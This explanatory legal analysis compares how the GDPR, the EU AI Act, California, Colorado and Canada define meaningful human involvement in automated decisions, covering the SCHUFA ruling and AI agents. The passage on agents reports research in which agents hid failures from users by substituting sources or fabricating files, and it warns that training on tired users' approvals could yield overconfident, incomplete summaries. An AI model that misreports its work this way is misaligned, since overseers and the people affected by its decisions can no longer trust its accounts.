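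The deployer has several duties that don't depend on a reviewer. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Depending on what the software records, these logs could help a regulator distinguish a recruiter who opens each file from one who approves everything unread.

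Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. The rejected job applicant should therefore learn that the employer used the software even if a recruiter made the final decision.

Article 26 of the AI Act contains one rule that closely resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. When police use a system to identify someone from biometric data after the event, for example from recorded footage, they may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on its output. The Act keeps the older approach for this particular danger, alongside its broader oversight duties.

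### How the AI Act differs from Article 22

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the recruiter's part in the decision determines whether the restrictions apply. The AI Act, by contrast, covers the hiring software because Annex III lists employment. The regulator then examines the recruiter's competence, training and authority to determine whether the employer has met its obligations.

The same careless recruiter therefore causes her employer different legal problems under each law. Under the GDPR, her rubber-stamping brings the decisions within Article 22. Under the AI Act, it may be evidence that the employer chose the wrong overseer or gave her too little support. Both laws give the employer a reason to exaggerate her role. But even an employer that does so successfully under the AI Act must still monitor the system, keep the logs and inform the people affected.

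Article 22 lets the rejected applicant demand that a person reconsider her case. Article 14 gives her no such right and protects her only indirectly, through the design of the system. Article 22 can also cover automated decisions that involve no AI, such as those made by the simple program that refuses every late benefit claim. That program is probably outside the AI Act.

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* presents the AI Act's demands as an addition to the GDPR's requirement of meaningful involvement. This is the better reading, since an employer may have to comply with both laws at once.

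### The duties don't apply until December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave the law its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It was published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A separate Digital Omnibus, which would amend Article 22 of the GDPR, is still under negotiation.

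The new date for the uses listed in Annex III, including employment, is 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, it is 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendments also clarify a grace period in Article 111 of the Act, so some older systems will have more time. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14. So in December 2026, an employer in the EU who uses hiring software has no duty under Article 14 or Article 26, and the GDPR remains the main source of any right to human involvement.

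### California: human involvement as a way out

California's regulations on "automated decisionmaking technology" cover businesses that use it to make significant decisions about people, including decisions on employment and lending. These businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations define the technology as one that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. According to the National Law Review, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

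The regulations also specify what counts as human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it doesn't meet this test, because she hasn't analysed the output. The test closely resembles the European guidelines on Article 22, but it has a firmer legal basis because California put it in the regulations themselves.

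If the recruiter meets the test, the software falls outside the definition and the business avoids the associated duties. Otherwise, Californians can opt out of the technology in some contexts and find out how a business used it to make a significant decision about them. Like the GDPR, California's rules therefore give businesses a reason to have a person review a case before the decision is made, and to overstate what that person does.

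The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the regulations, narrowed this definition during drafting. An earlier version also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, which would have included many scores and recommendations that a recruiter properly considers. The EU made a similar change when it dropped "predominantly" from Article 22. Some businesses still thought the definition too broad. Another objector worried that, because the agency had also deleted its definition of AI, companies would claim exemption by calling their algorithms AI. The agency replied that the rules apply whether or not the technology uses AI.

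California also requires businesses to assess risks and, above certain revenues, to commission cybersecurity audits, with the first reports due in April 2028. These duties involve people far removed from individual decisions. The cybersecurity audits check how a company protects data, so a company could pass one even if its hiring software rejected good applicants for bad reasons.

### Colorado's two definitions of "meaningful human review"

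Colorado regulates how state and local agencies, including public universities, use facial recognition. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition*, an agency must submit any resulting decision to meaningful human review if it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. This covers decisions to grant or refuse housing, insurance, a job or health care, as well as decisions in criminal justice.

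Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-18-301* defines meaningful human review as "review or oversight" by one or more people who have the required training and the authority to alter the decision. According to FindLaw's *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 24. Government State § 24-18-305*, the training must cover what the technology can and can't do, how to interpret and act on its output and, where relevant, the review requirement itself.

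This definition describes what the reviewer could do, but it doesn't expressly require her to compare the photographs, look at other evidence or disagree with the software when it is wrong. A court might read some of that into the word "meaningful", but a trained official who confirms every match could at least argue that she complied. The agency's other duties may matter more in practice. It must test the technology in operational conditions before using it for such decisions, train its operators, and keep records that allow outsiders to audit it.

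Colorado has replaced its wider AI law, a 2024 act that never took effect. That act would have imposed duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to start, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports. The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it replaces duties of care, risk assessments and notices to the attorney general with notices about the use of technology in consequential decisions.

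The new act nevertheless covers many decisions that a person makes. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when the output of automated technology "materially influences" a decision about matters such as employment, education, housing, lending or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. An employer whose recruiter carefully considers a score before rejecting an applicant would fall outside California's rules, but Colorado's act would still cover that employer if the score affected the result.

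Deployers must tell people beforehand that they use the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain what part it played. The person can then ask for meaningful human review. Colorado now demands much more of this reviewer than of the one in its facial recognition law. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, be trained for the task, and know the output's intended use, its material limitations and the main factors behind it. She must also consider the available, relevant primary evidence and "not default to the system output". These last two conditions concern how she reviews each case, so authority and training alone won't satisfy them.

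The right to this review is more limited than its definition suggests. The deployer has to offer it only after an adverse decision, if the person asks, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company with thousands of rejected applicants could argue that reviewing them all would cost too much, even though a faulty score does the most damage when it rejects many people. Individuals can't sue under the act itself. The attorney general enforces it and, if a violation can be fixed, generally has to give the offender 60 days to fix it before taking action.

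The act covers work only if it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and it excludes certain fraud-prevention activities. A self-employed driver in Colorado who lost an account for suspected fraud, as Uber drivers did in Europe, might therefore have no right to human review. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on disclosures and human review, and may clarify what "materially influence" means. The National Law Review warned businesses that the rules might not be final until close to that date.

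Developers must also tell deployers about the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations, and categories of training data, as far as they know the latter. They must provide instructions for monitoring and human review. If someone sues for discrimination under the state's existing laws, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each was to blame. A contract generally can't shift a party's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other. A recruiter's presence at the end of the process therefore doesn't by itself free the company that built the software from liability.

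### Canada: more human involvement as the impact rises

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments when they use software in administrative decisions, those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It is a government instruction to its own officials and doesn't cover private employers. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive applies to partial as well as full automation, including cases where "there is a human in the loop". One of its examples is software that filters applicants for public service jobs.

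The Canadian rule covers more decision support than Colorado's. The directive applies to systems that summarise relevant information about someone so that an officer can decide on eligibility. Colorado excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. The Canadian position is safer because a summary can influence an officer through what it leaves out. However, Canada excludes systems that only apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. The program that refuses late benefit claims would probably be exempt if a regulation fixed the deadline and left no room for judgment.

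The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to first complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At Levels I and II, where the expected impact is little or moderate, the software may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, where the expected impact is high or very high, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a person must make the final decision. The government amended the directive in June 2025, but according to its May 2026 guidance, the extent of human involvement still increases with the impact level.

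That guidance, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, also explains the scoring. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards such as consultation and data quality, worth up to 77. A project reaches Level III when it scores above 50% for risk. If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it deducts 15% from the project's risk score.

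The deduction can determine whether a human is required. A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is Level III, so a person must make each final decision. With good safeguards, its score falls to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II, and the software may decide alone. In effect, Canada lets a department replace the person who makes the final decision with better work by people earlier in the process. That is sensible if the earlier work reduces errors, but the department answers the questions about its own work. The instructions also tell it to choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know an answer, so not knowing about a risk can lower the score. However, departments must publish the results, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

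Many other people have duties under the directive. A senior official is responsible for compliance, and the department must test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch. The 2023 text requires at least one outside expert to review the system at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV, unless the department publishes the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system. When a department buys proprietary software, it must keep the right to inspect and test the software and to let outsiders audit it. The directive therefore covers the person who signs the purchase contract, whom the single-decision definition leaves out.

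### How the rules compare

| Rule and date | What triggers it | What the human must be able to do | Duties beyond the individual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (since 2018) | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Assess all the relevant data and change the outcome | None for the designer or seller under this article |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (December 2027 or August 2028) | The system is high-risk | Understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias; two people confirm some biometric identifications | The provider designs for oversight; the deployer chooses competent people, monitors the system and keeps logs |
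| California regulations (January 2027) | Technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in a significant decision | Interpret and analyse the output with other information, and change the decision; if so, the rules on this technology don't apply | Mainly for the business using the technology, which must also assess risks |
| Colorado facial recognition law (in force) | An agency's use of facial recognition leads to a significant decision | Alter the decision, after training | The agency tests the technology, trains operators and keeps records |
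| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 (January 2027) | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | Consider the evidence, understand the output and override the decision, without defaulting to the output | The developer documents uses, data and limits, and can share fault for discrimination |
| Canadian directive (systems since April 2020) | A federal system makes or supports an administrative decision | At Levels III and IV, intervene at set points and make the final decision | Officials assess, test and approve the system; experts review it; buyers secure access for audits |

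Crootof and colleagues criticise regulators for looking only at a person's part in one decision. That criticism fits Article 22 and California's definition well, because under both, the reviewer's conduct in a particular case can determine whether the main protections apply. It fits the AI Act and the Canadian directive badly, because these bind people who design, buy, test or approve a system, whoever makes the final decision. Canada first issued its directive in 2019, so the generalisation was already too broad when the article was published in 2023, although the professors did acknowledge that some newer proposals addressed whole systems.

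Their narrower point about definitions is more convincing. Even in the AI Act, the "human" in human oversight is someone who watches the system while it is in use. The engineer who sets the hiring threshold at 60 works for a provider with legal duties, but her choice doesn't count as human involvement in the rejections that follow. Colorado requires the developer to describe the system's limitations to the employer, but not to reduce them.

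The law has also not moved steadily towards the critics' position. Colorado's legislature repealed requirements for risk assessments and duties of care before anyone had to comply with them, but kept a right to have individual decisions reviewed. The AI Act's duties on hiring software are still a year away. Of the rules in the table, only Article 22 applies to a private employer choosing between job applicants in December 2026, and only in Europe.

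## What counts as one decision when many steps lead to it?

Article 22, California's rules and the single-decision definition all depend on whether a person took part in "the decision", which assumes that there is only one. But software often handles some steps of a process while people handle others, so whether a person took part depends on which step a court treats as the decision.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for five jobs. Software scores every application and forwards the 50 with the highest scores to a recruiter, who reads them carefully and chooses five. The employer can truthfully say that a person chose everybody it hired. But of the 995 people rejected, the recruiter considered only 45. The software rejected the other 950 without anyone looking at their applications.

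Article 22 protects individuals, so the natural approach is to consider each applicant separately. The applicant ranked 51st lost her chance of a job when the software applied the cut-off. The recruiter may have read the other 50 files carefully, but took no part in rejecting her and had no opportunity to put her back. On this view, a solely automated decision about who reaches the shortlist is followed by a human decision about who gets a job.

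Britain's ICO seems to take the same view. Its *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that an employer's system may reject them for scoring below a set threshold before a recruiter can review the application. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. These employers should therefore have had more safeguards than the ICO found evidence of. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *Algorithms in the hiring room*, thinks many employers will have assumed they were covered because a recruiter or manager reviews a shortlist at some point. The employers volunteered to talk and the ICO didn't audit them, so its findings suggest the mistake is common but don't show how common.

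The ICO also expects employers that use meaningful human involvement to apply it consistently to every candidate within a hiring stage. If the recruiter rereads 20 of the 950 rejected applications as a spot check, she may discover that the threshold is too high, which could help everyone, but she still hasn't considered the other 930 people.

The same uncertainty about where the decision lies affects official statistics. According to the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), only 1% of British businesses handling digitised personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, and 10% of large ones. Many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and the ICO infers that true use is low because many of these systems keep some human involvement. That inference is hard to reconcile with the ICO's finding that many employers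 misapply this label in recruitment. An employer with 1,000 applicants and one careful recruiter could honestly report either that it uses automated decision-making or that it does not.

### Sorting the queue and flagging files

The legal answer becomes less clear if the software only ranks the 1,000 applications and doesn't reject anybody. Suppose the recruiter reads from the top and stops after 60, when she has found five good candidates. The other 940 people receive a standard email a week later.

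The employer can argue that the software rejected no one and that the recruiter, who was free to read further, ended the search. The applicant in 700th place can reply that her rank was the reason nobody read her file. But a rank, unlike a cut-off, doesn't fix the outcome by itself. With 200 vacancies, the recruiter might well have reached number 700. The applicant's argument is strongest if the employer knows that its recruiters never get past the first hundred files, because the hundredth place then works as an unwritten cut-off.

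Article 22 probably doesn't apply if the recruiter reads all 1,000 files in order of score and really assesses each one. The order may still affect her judgment, because she reads the high scorers when she is fresh and the low scorers when she is tired and has already found people she likes.

Software can also choose which cases get extra checks. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims. Its software flags 50 as possible fraud for an official to examine and pays the other 950 automatically. This reverses the hiring example, because a person considers only the claims that the software found suspicious. The other 950 claimants received solely automated decisions, but few will object because they were paid.

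An official decides whether the 50 flagged claimants get their money, but the software alone determined who had to wait, produce documents and answer questions. Whether that was a decision under Article 22 depends on how seriously the check affected the claimant. A two-day delay probably wouldn't be serious enough, but two months without money for rent might be. This matters because British public bodies use software for Universal Credit risk scoring, child maintenance compliance and choosing which taxpayers to investigate. All three appear on a public register that, according to the ICO's impact assessment, listed more than 100 algorithmic tools in November 2025.

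### What a focus on the last step misses

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale argued that Article 22 is hard to apply when a process has several stages, some automated and some manual, and that focusing on the final step can hide what happened before it. They identified five complications, using simplified examples modelled on real systems.

They call one of these selective automation. An organisation may generally provide adequate human review but automate the outcome for some people. A bank, for instance, might have a loan officer examine every application except those with very low scores, which its software refuses. An auditor looking at the whole process would find plenty of human involvement, even though no person reviewed the applications that the software refused.

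It can also be unclear which step counts as the decision. In the hiring example, it could be the score, the cut-off, the shortlist or the final choice of five people. The answer determines which organisation or employee is responsible. If the score is the decision, the company that calculates it may have duties to the applicant, but if only the final choice counts, those duties fall on the employer.

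Binns and Veale also ask whether a step's significance depends on its possible effects on a person or only its actual ones. A fraud flag could stop a claimant's income, but an official may clear most flagged claims within an hour. If only actual effects count, the benefits office can't tell in advance which claimants Article 22 protects, but counting possible effects means it must offer safeguards to many people who will hardly notice the check.

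Early automated steps can also rule out outcomes even when a person has the final say. The recruiter can choose freely among the 50 people on her list, and could satisfy every part of the European guidelines on meaningful involvement while doing so. But she can't hire the person in 51st place, because she has authority only over the applicants the software left on her list.

Lastly, focusing on the final step may distract lawyers from the importance of the earlier ones. Suppose the software estimates each applicant's perseverance from the video, and the recruiter sees this estimate as one line in a longer profile. She weighs it against the CV and makes up her own mind. Article 22 probably doesn't apply, although a faulty estimate could count slightly against the same people in every application they make. The rest of the GDPR, including its rules on accuracy, still covers the estimate, but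 the applicant has no right under Article 22 to contest it.

Binns and Veale concluded that courts and regulators would struggle to find interpretations that are clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases. The problem isn't confined to Europe. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, published a review of their article noting that many other jurisdictions have similar default prohibitions. Simplified examples show that an organisation could satisfy the rules on human involvement by improving only the last step, even when an earlier step matters more to most of the people affected. They can't show how often people lose protection this way.

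Treating every automated step as a decision would bring in many minor ones. Hiring software may remove duplicate applications, convert files and sort them by date before it scores anybody. Few of these steps affect anyone seriously, so the condition that a decision must have significant effects would exclude most of them. But that condition does little to settle whether a step counts when it matters only in combination with a later one, such as calculating a score that a bank then uses to refuse a loan.

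### The SCHUFA judgment

A score of that kind led to the Court of Justice's first interpretation of Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to make future payments and sells the results to lenders and other businesses. In *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the German lawyer Thomas Helbing writes that the case began when a consumer could not get credit because of a SCHUFA score. The consumer asked the agency to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase data.

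SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so the consumer sued the state. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

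If SCHUFA was right that it made no decision, neither company might have to explain the score to the consumer. Article 22 wouldn't apply to SCHUFA, even though it calculated the score automatically. The lender, which refused the loan, could avoid Article 22 if an employee had considered the application, and it usually wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court went through the three conditions of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's calculation met the condition about automated processing because it was profiling done by software. For the condition about significant effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a low score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking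 Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). The score therefore affected the consumer significantly, even though another company sent the refusal.

The Court held that an agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that any harm came only from its customers' independent decisions, as the National Law Review explains. The Court also reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them, and that the consumer would lose the right to an explanation from the only company able to give one.

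After the ruling, a court looks for human involvement mainly in how the score was produced. Nobody at SCHUFA considered the consumer's case, so the score was automated. The bank employee's role matters mainly as evidence of how much the bank relied on the score. The agency is still subject to Article 22 if an employee reads each file but refuses everyone with a low score. According to Law360, the judgment covers cases in which people took part but followed the scores for almost all credit decisions.

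The ruling did not by itself make SCHUFA's scoring unlawful. The Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden. According to the law firm Michalsons, the judges there had to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of credit scoring. They had already expressed serious doubts that the exemption was compatible with EU law.

### How much reliance is enough?

The judgment closes much of the gap that Binns and Veale described for scores that nearly settle the outcome. The lawyers Lölfing and Boardman state the general lesson in their title, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. A company can no longer assume that Article 22 doesn't apply to it because another organisation or department takes the final step.

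In the hiring example, the ruling adds little for the 950 people the software rejected, because Article 22 already covered them, but it could matter for the 45 the recruiter turned down. If she sees the scores and has picked the top five from every shortlist for a year, she is drawing strongly on the ranking, and the ranking may be the real decision. The ranking probably isn't the decision if she often hires the person in 30th place. The ruling might also help the applicant in 700th place whose file nobody opened, since a low rank almost always led to rejection. A court would have to extend the reasoning to cover that applicant, because the credit case concerned a score from a separate company and a refusal that somebody had actually made.

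The Court didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. The German lenders in the SCHUFA case refused applicants with low scores in "almost all cases", but a lower rate might also be enough. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores would resemble those lenders. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a bank draws strongly on scores if it refuses 70% of applicants with low scores and 40% of those with good ones. A low score there makes refusal much more likely, but many applicants with low scores still get a loan.

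Even the first bank's figure is ambiguous, since careful staff may also agree with an accurate score nearly every time. The best evidence would come from applications where the score conflicts with other information, such as a low score for someone with a secure salary and large savings. A bank that refuses even those people is relying heavily on the score. Outsiders rarely see such files, and a rejected customer would have to get them from the bank or ask a regulator to do so.

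Whether a score counts as a decision can also depend on how the customer uses it. An agency might sell the same score to a bank that follows it and to a landlord who barely looks at it. On the Court's wording, Article 22 covers the agency's calculation for the bank but not for the landlord. The agency may not know how each customer uses the score, although its own legal duties depend on this. The sensible course is to treat every score as a possible decision, but that costs money and the judgment doesn't clearly require it.

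A decision may also escape the rule if it rests on several weak influences. An employer could combine a CV score, a video score, a personality test and a background check from four companies. The recruiter might not draw strongly on any one of them and still reject everyone who does badly on average. Each supplier could then say that its own product didn't determine the outcome. It would be better to ask how strongly the employer relied on the combined result, which the employer itself produced, but SCHUFA concerned one score from one agency.

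An Austrian court later applied the reasoning beyond credit and contracts. Austria's public employment service had developed software to estimate each jobseeker's chances of finding work and sort people into groups that could receive different support. The data protection authority banned the system, but a lower court overturned the ban, relying on the fact that counsellors kept the final say. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside. It held that the counsellors' formal power to disagree didn't settle the matter, because the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it decisively shaped what they did. The lower court therefore had to find out how counsellors used the estimate.

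The Court of Justice followed the same approach in its February 2025 ruling on explanations. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled on what explanation of the assessment the customer could demand, even though it was the phone company that had refused the contract. The case shows that the SCHUFA reasoning can apply to small contracts, but the Court didn't specify how heavily a company must rely on an assessment for it to apply.

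SCHUFA binds courts throughout the EU that face a similar question, according to the CJEU's press release. British courts may take it into account but aren't bound by it, because it was decided after the United Kingdom left the EU. The ICO's impact assessment acknowledges that the British reforms have created a greater need for clarity about what counts as a "decision". The new statutory test of "no meaningful human involvement" doesn't provide that clarity, because a court has to identify the decision before it can ask whether a human was meaningfully involved in it.

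### AI agents: action, task or permission?

A credit score enters a process at a known point, but an AI agent chooses many of its own steps as it works, so the organisation using it may not know beforehand where the important ones will be. Suppose an employer gives an agent access to its mailbox and applicant database and tells it to find candidates for the same five jobs. The agent reads the 1,000 applications, looks up former employers, chooses criteria, writes summaries, invites 50 people to interviews and sends 950 rejections. This might take several thousand actions.

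One possibility is to treat each action as a separate decision. Most actions, such as opening a file, affect nobody, so the employer could require a person's approval only before the agent sends a rejection. In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (2026), the consultant Carl Heaton similarly advises small businesses to have a person approve decisions about money, jobs or access to a service until the business is confident in the agent.

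But the person approving the rejection may see only the agent's summary, which says the applicant has little relevant experience. The agent made the judgment that mattered when it wrote that summary. A manager who spends ten seconds on each of the 950 rejections will finish in under three hours without reading any of the applications. At three minutes each, she will need more than 47 hours, and the employer will lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

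The employer could instead treat the whole task as one decision and have the manager approve the final list. This would involve her in the task, but she would settle the outcome for 950 people with one click. Unless she had considered their individual circumstances, her involvement would fail the European guidelines' test for each of them. Approving a batch can be meaningful if the batch is small or the cases are alike, but it is a poor substitute for individually assessing a thousand people with different careers.

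Lawyers might also look for the human decision in the permission the manager gave the agent at the start. If she told it to refuse anyone without a nursing licence and bring her all the other applications, she set a clear rule and the agent only checks whether it applies. The ICO's draft guidance might not count this as automated decision-making, because it excludes systems that merely apply human rules. If she told the agent to refuse anyone who seemed unsuitable, she left the judgment to the agent. She knew nothing about the applicants when she gave that instruction, so it is hard to see how she took a meaningful part in rejecting any of them. The ICO discounts the work of designers because it comes before any real decision, and the same is true of her instruction. Limits set in advance may still be a good way to control agents, but that is a question about regulation, not about who made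 a particular decision.

The wording of Article 22 suggests a better answer than any of these. It protects a person from a decision that significantly affects her, so a court can start with what happened to her and work back to the step that largely determined it. That step was the manager's rule for the applicant without a licence and the agent's assessment for the applicant whom the agent classed as inexperienced, whoever approved the email. SCHUFA supports this approach because the Court looked past the lender's refusal to the score behind it. No court has yet had to apply that reasoning to a process in which the steps change from one case to the next.

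Working backwards also requires a reliable record of what the agent did and what the person saw. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* gives several reasons to doubt that people will manage this well. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to approve actions, check results and anticipate problems while pursuing their own goals. The agent generates plans, reasoning and messages faster than users can read them. After many approval requests, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

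Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could get worse over time. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce agents that write more confident summaries and leave out complications. Errors would then be even harder for later users to notice.

This position paper reports no experiment of its own. It draws on decades of research on automation and on newer work about chatbots and agents. One study it cites found that experienced software developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other support comes from developers' own accounts of tedious approval work and from early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.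 The case for approval fatigue is fairly strong, because research on older automated systems also supports it. The claim that agents cause a lasting loss of skill rests more on extrapolation. Much of the direct evidence about agents also comes from programmers checking their own projects, who can run the code and see whether it works, whereas a manager who rejects job applicants usually never learns which of them would have been good at the job.

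Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that users judge the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions partway through a longer plan. This is a good reason to expect that adapting to agents will be harder, though it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

The remedies in the paper correspond loosely to the three possible units of decision. "Action gating" requires explicit verification before an agent takes a consequential step. Under "batch review", the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes together. "Bounded autonomy" sets in advance what the agent may do without asking. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to combine several measures because none is enough alone. But they designed these measures to preserve people's attention, and an employer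 that adopted all of them could still be making solely automated decisions under Article 22.

British regulators have begun to ask how the law should apply to agents. In a January 2026 report, the ICO observed that automated decision-making by agents implies minimal human involvement and may still have legal or significant effects on people. It also stressed suppliers' responsibility, because people are unlikely to be able to correct an agent that works at speeds or on tasks they find hard to understand.

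The ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents on 8 October 2026. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said at the time, "The fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The 37-page document covers six themes, including automated decision-making. For each, it describes the difficulty, the ICO's current expectations and the evidence the ICO wants. The document is not binding, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, but the responses will inform the statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

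In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026), Rijo counted 30 separate requests for evidence from the ICO, five about automated decisions. In the most specific of those five, the ICO asks how logging can support compliant "multi-stage decisions". The ICO thus recognises that an agent's decision may take several steps, and it is looking for practical ways to reconstruct them. Under security and transparency, it also asks about tamper-evident records, summaries that people receive after a task, and audit trails of what an agent did and whose data it used.

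An agent's own summaries would be weak evidence by themselves. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures from their users, for example by substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach or by fabricating files. They recommend checking an agent's account against the raw log of its actions. A rejected applicant would need the same check to find out whether the agent had read her whole CV before it called her inexperienced.

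The call for evidence closed on 20 November. A week earlier, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

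## Which people does the single-decision definition leave out?

The single-decision definition leaves out everyone who shapes an automated decision without taking part in it. For the hiring software, these are the people who designed it, chose its data, decided what it should predict, bought it, set its cut-off and checked how well it worked. Crootof and colleagues object that every automated system involves many people, even when humans are off the loop, and that regulators who focus on one decision overlook most of them.

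Hiring software may reject an applicant without anyone reading her file. The developer might have trained it on the records of 2,000 employees and counted those promoted within three years as good hires. An employee who did excellent work but spent one of those years on parental leave could then count as a bad hire, and the software might learn to mark down people like her. Winning promotion quickly is also different from doing the job well, and the employer may not have noticed which of the two the software predicts. A manager who evaluates the software a year later will probably look at how the new recruits are doing, so she will learn nothing about the good applicants it rejected, who now work elsewhere.

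Crootof and colleagues conclude that automated decision-making is "humans all the way down". This is hard to dispute as a description, since somebody always decides to build a system and use it. Whether the law should change as a result depends on how much these earlier choices affect outcomes, and on whether the law overlooks the people who make them. The EU's AI Act and Canada's directive already give duties to some of those people.

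### Why there is always somebody

Jones argued that humans will always be in the loop, starting from an observation the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published in 1983. Designers automate tasks because they consider human operators slow and unreliable, but designers are human too and can build their own mistakes into the machine. They also automate the easy tasks, leaving operators with the hard ones and with whatever goes wrong. The more reliable the system, the more training operators need, because they get little practice but still have to handle the rare failures. Automation therefore changes what people do in a system more than it removes them.

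Jones then examined five cases in which lawmakers or courts responded to automation, often by putting a person into a process or taking one out. In 1893 the US Congress required railways to fit automatic couplers to their freight cars, because workers were dying and losing limbs when they joined cars by hand. In 1894, one railway employee in 428 died at work and one in 33 was injured. After the railways had complied, the rates rose to one in 357 and one in 19. Jones concludes that Congress ignored how workers dealt with the cars and with each other. Her figures are limited evidence for this, because they cover railway employees in general and can't show what would have happened without the couplers. Busier lines or better reporting might explain part of the increase.

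Jones's example of red-light cameras is more convincing. The cameras reduce the number of drivers who run red lights, but she cites growing evidence that they have made many junctions more dangerous. Drivers brake differently when they know a camera is there, and more cars run into them from behind. The authorities had automated the police officer's part of the system without considering the part drivers play in it.

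Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, made a related argument to computer scientists trying to build fair algorithms. They wrote that "technical systems are subsystems", meaning that software is only one part of a court, an employer or some other institution. They see fairness as a property of the institution. Designers fall into what the paper calls the "Framing Trap" when they promise fairness without modelling the whole system that is supposed to be fair.

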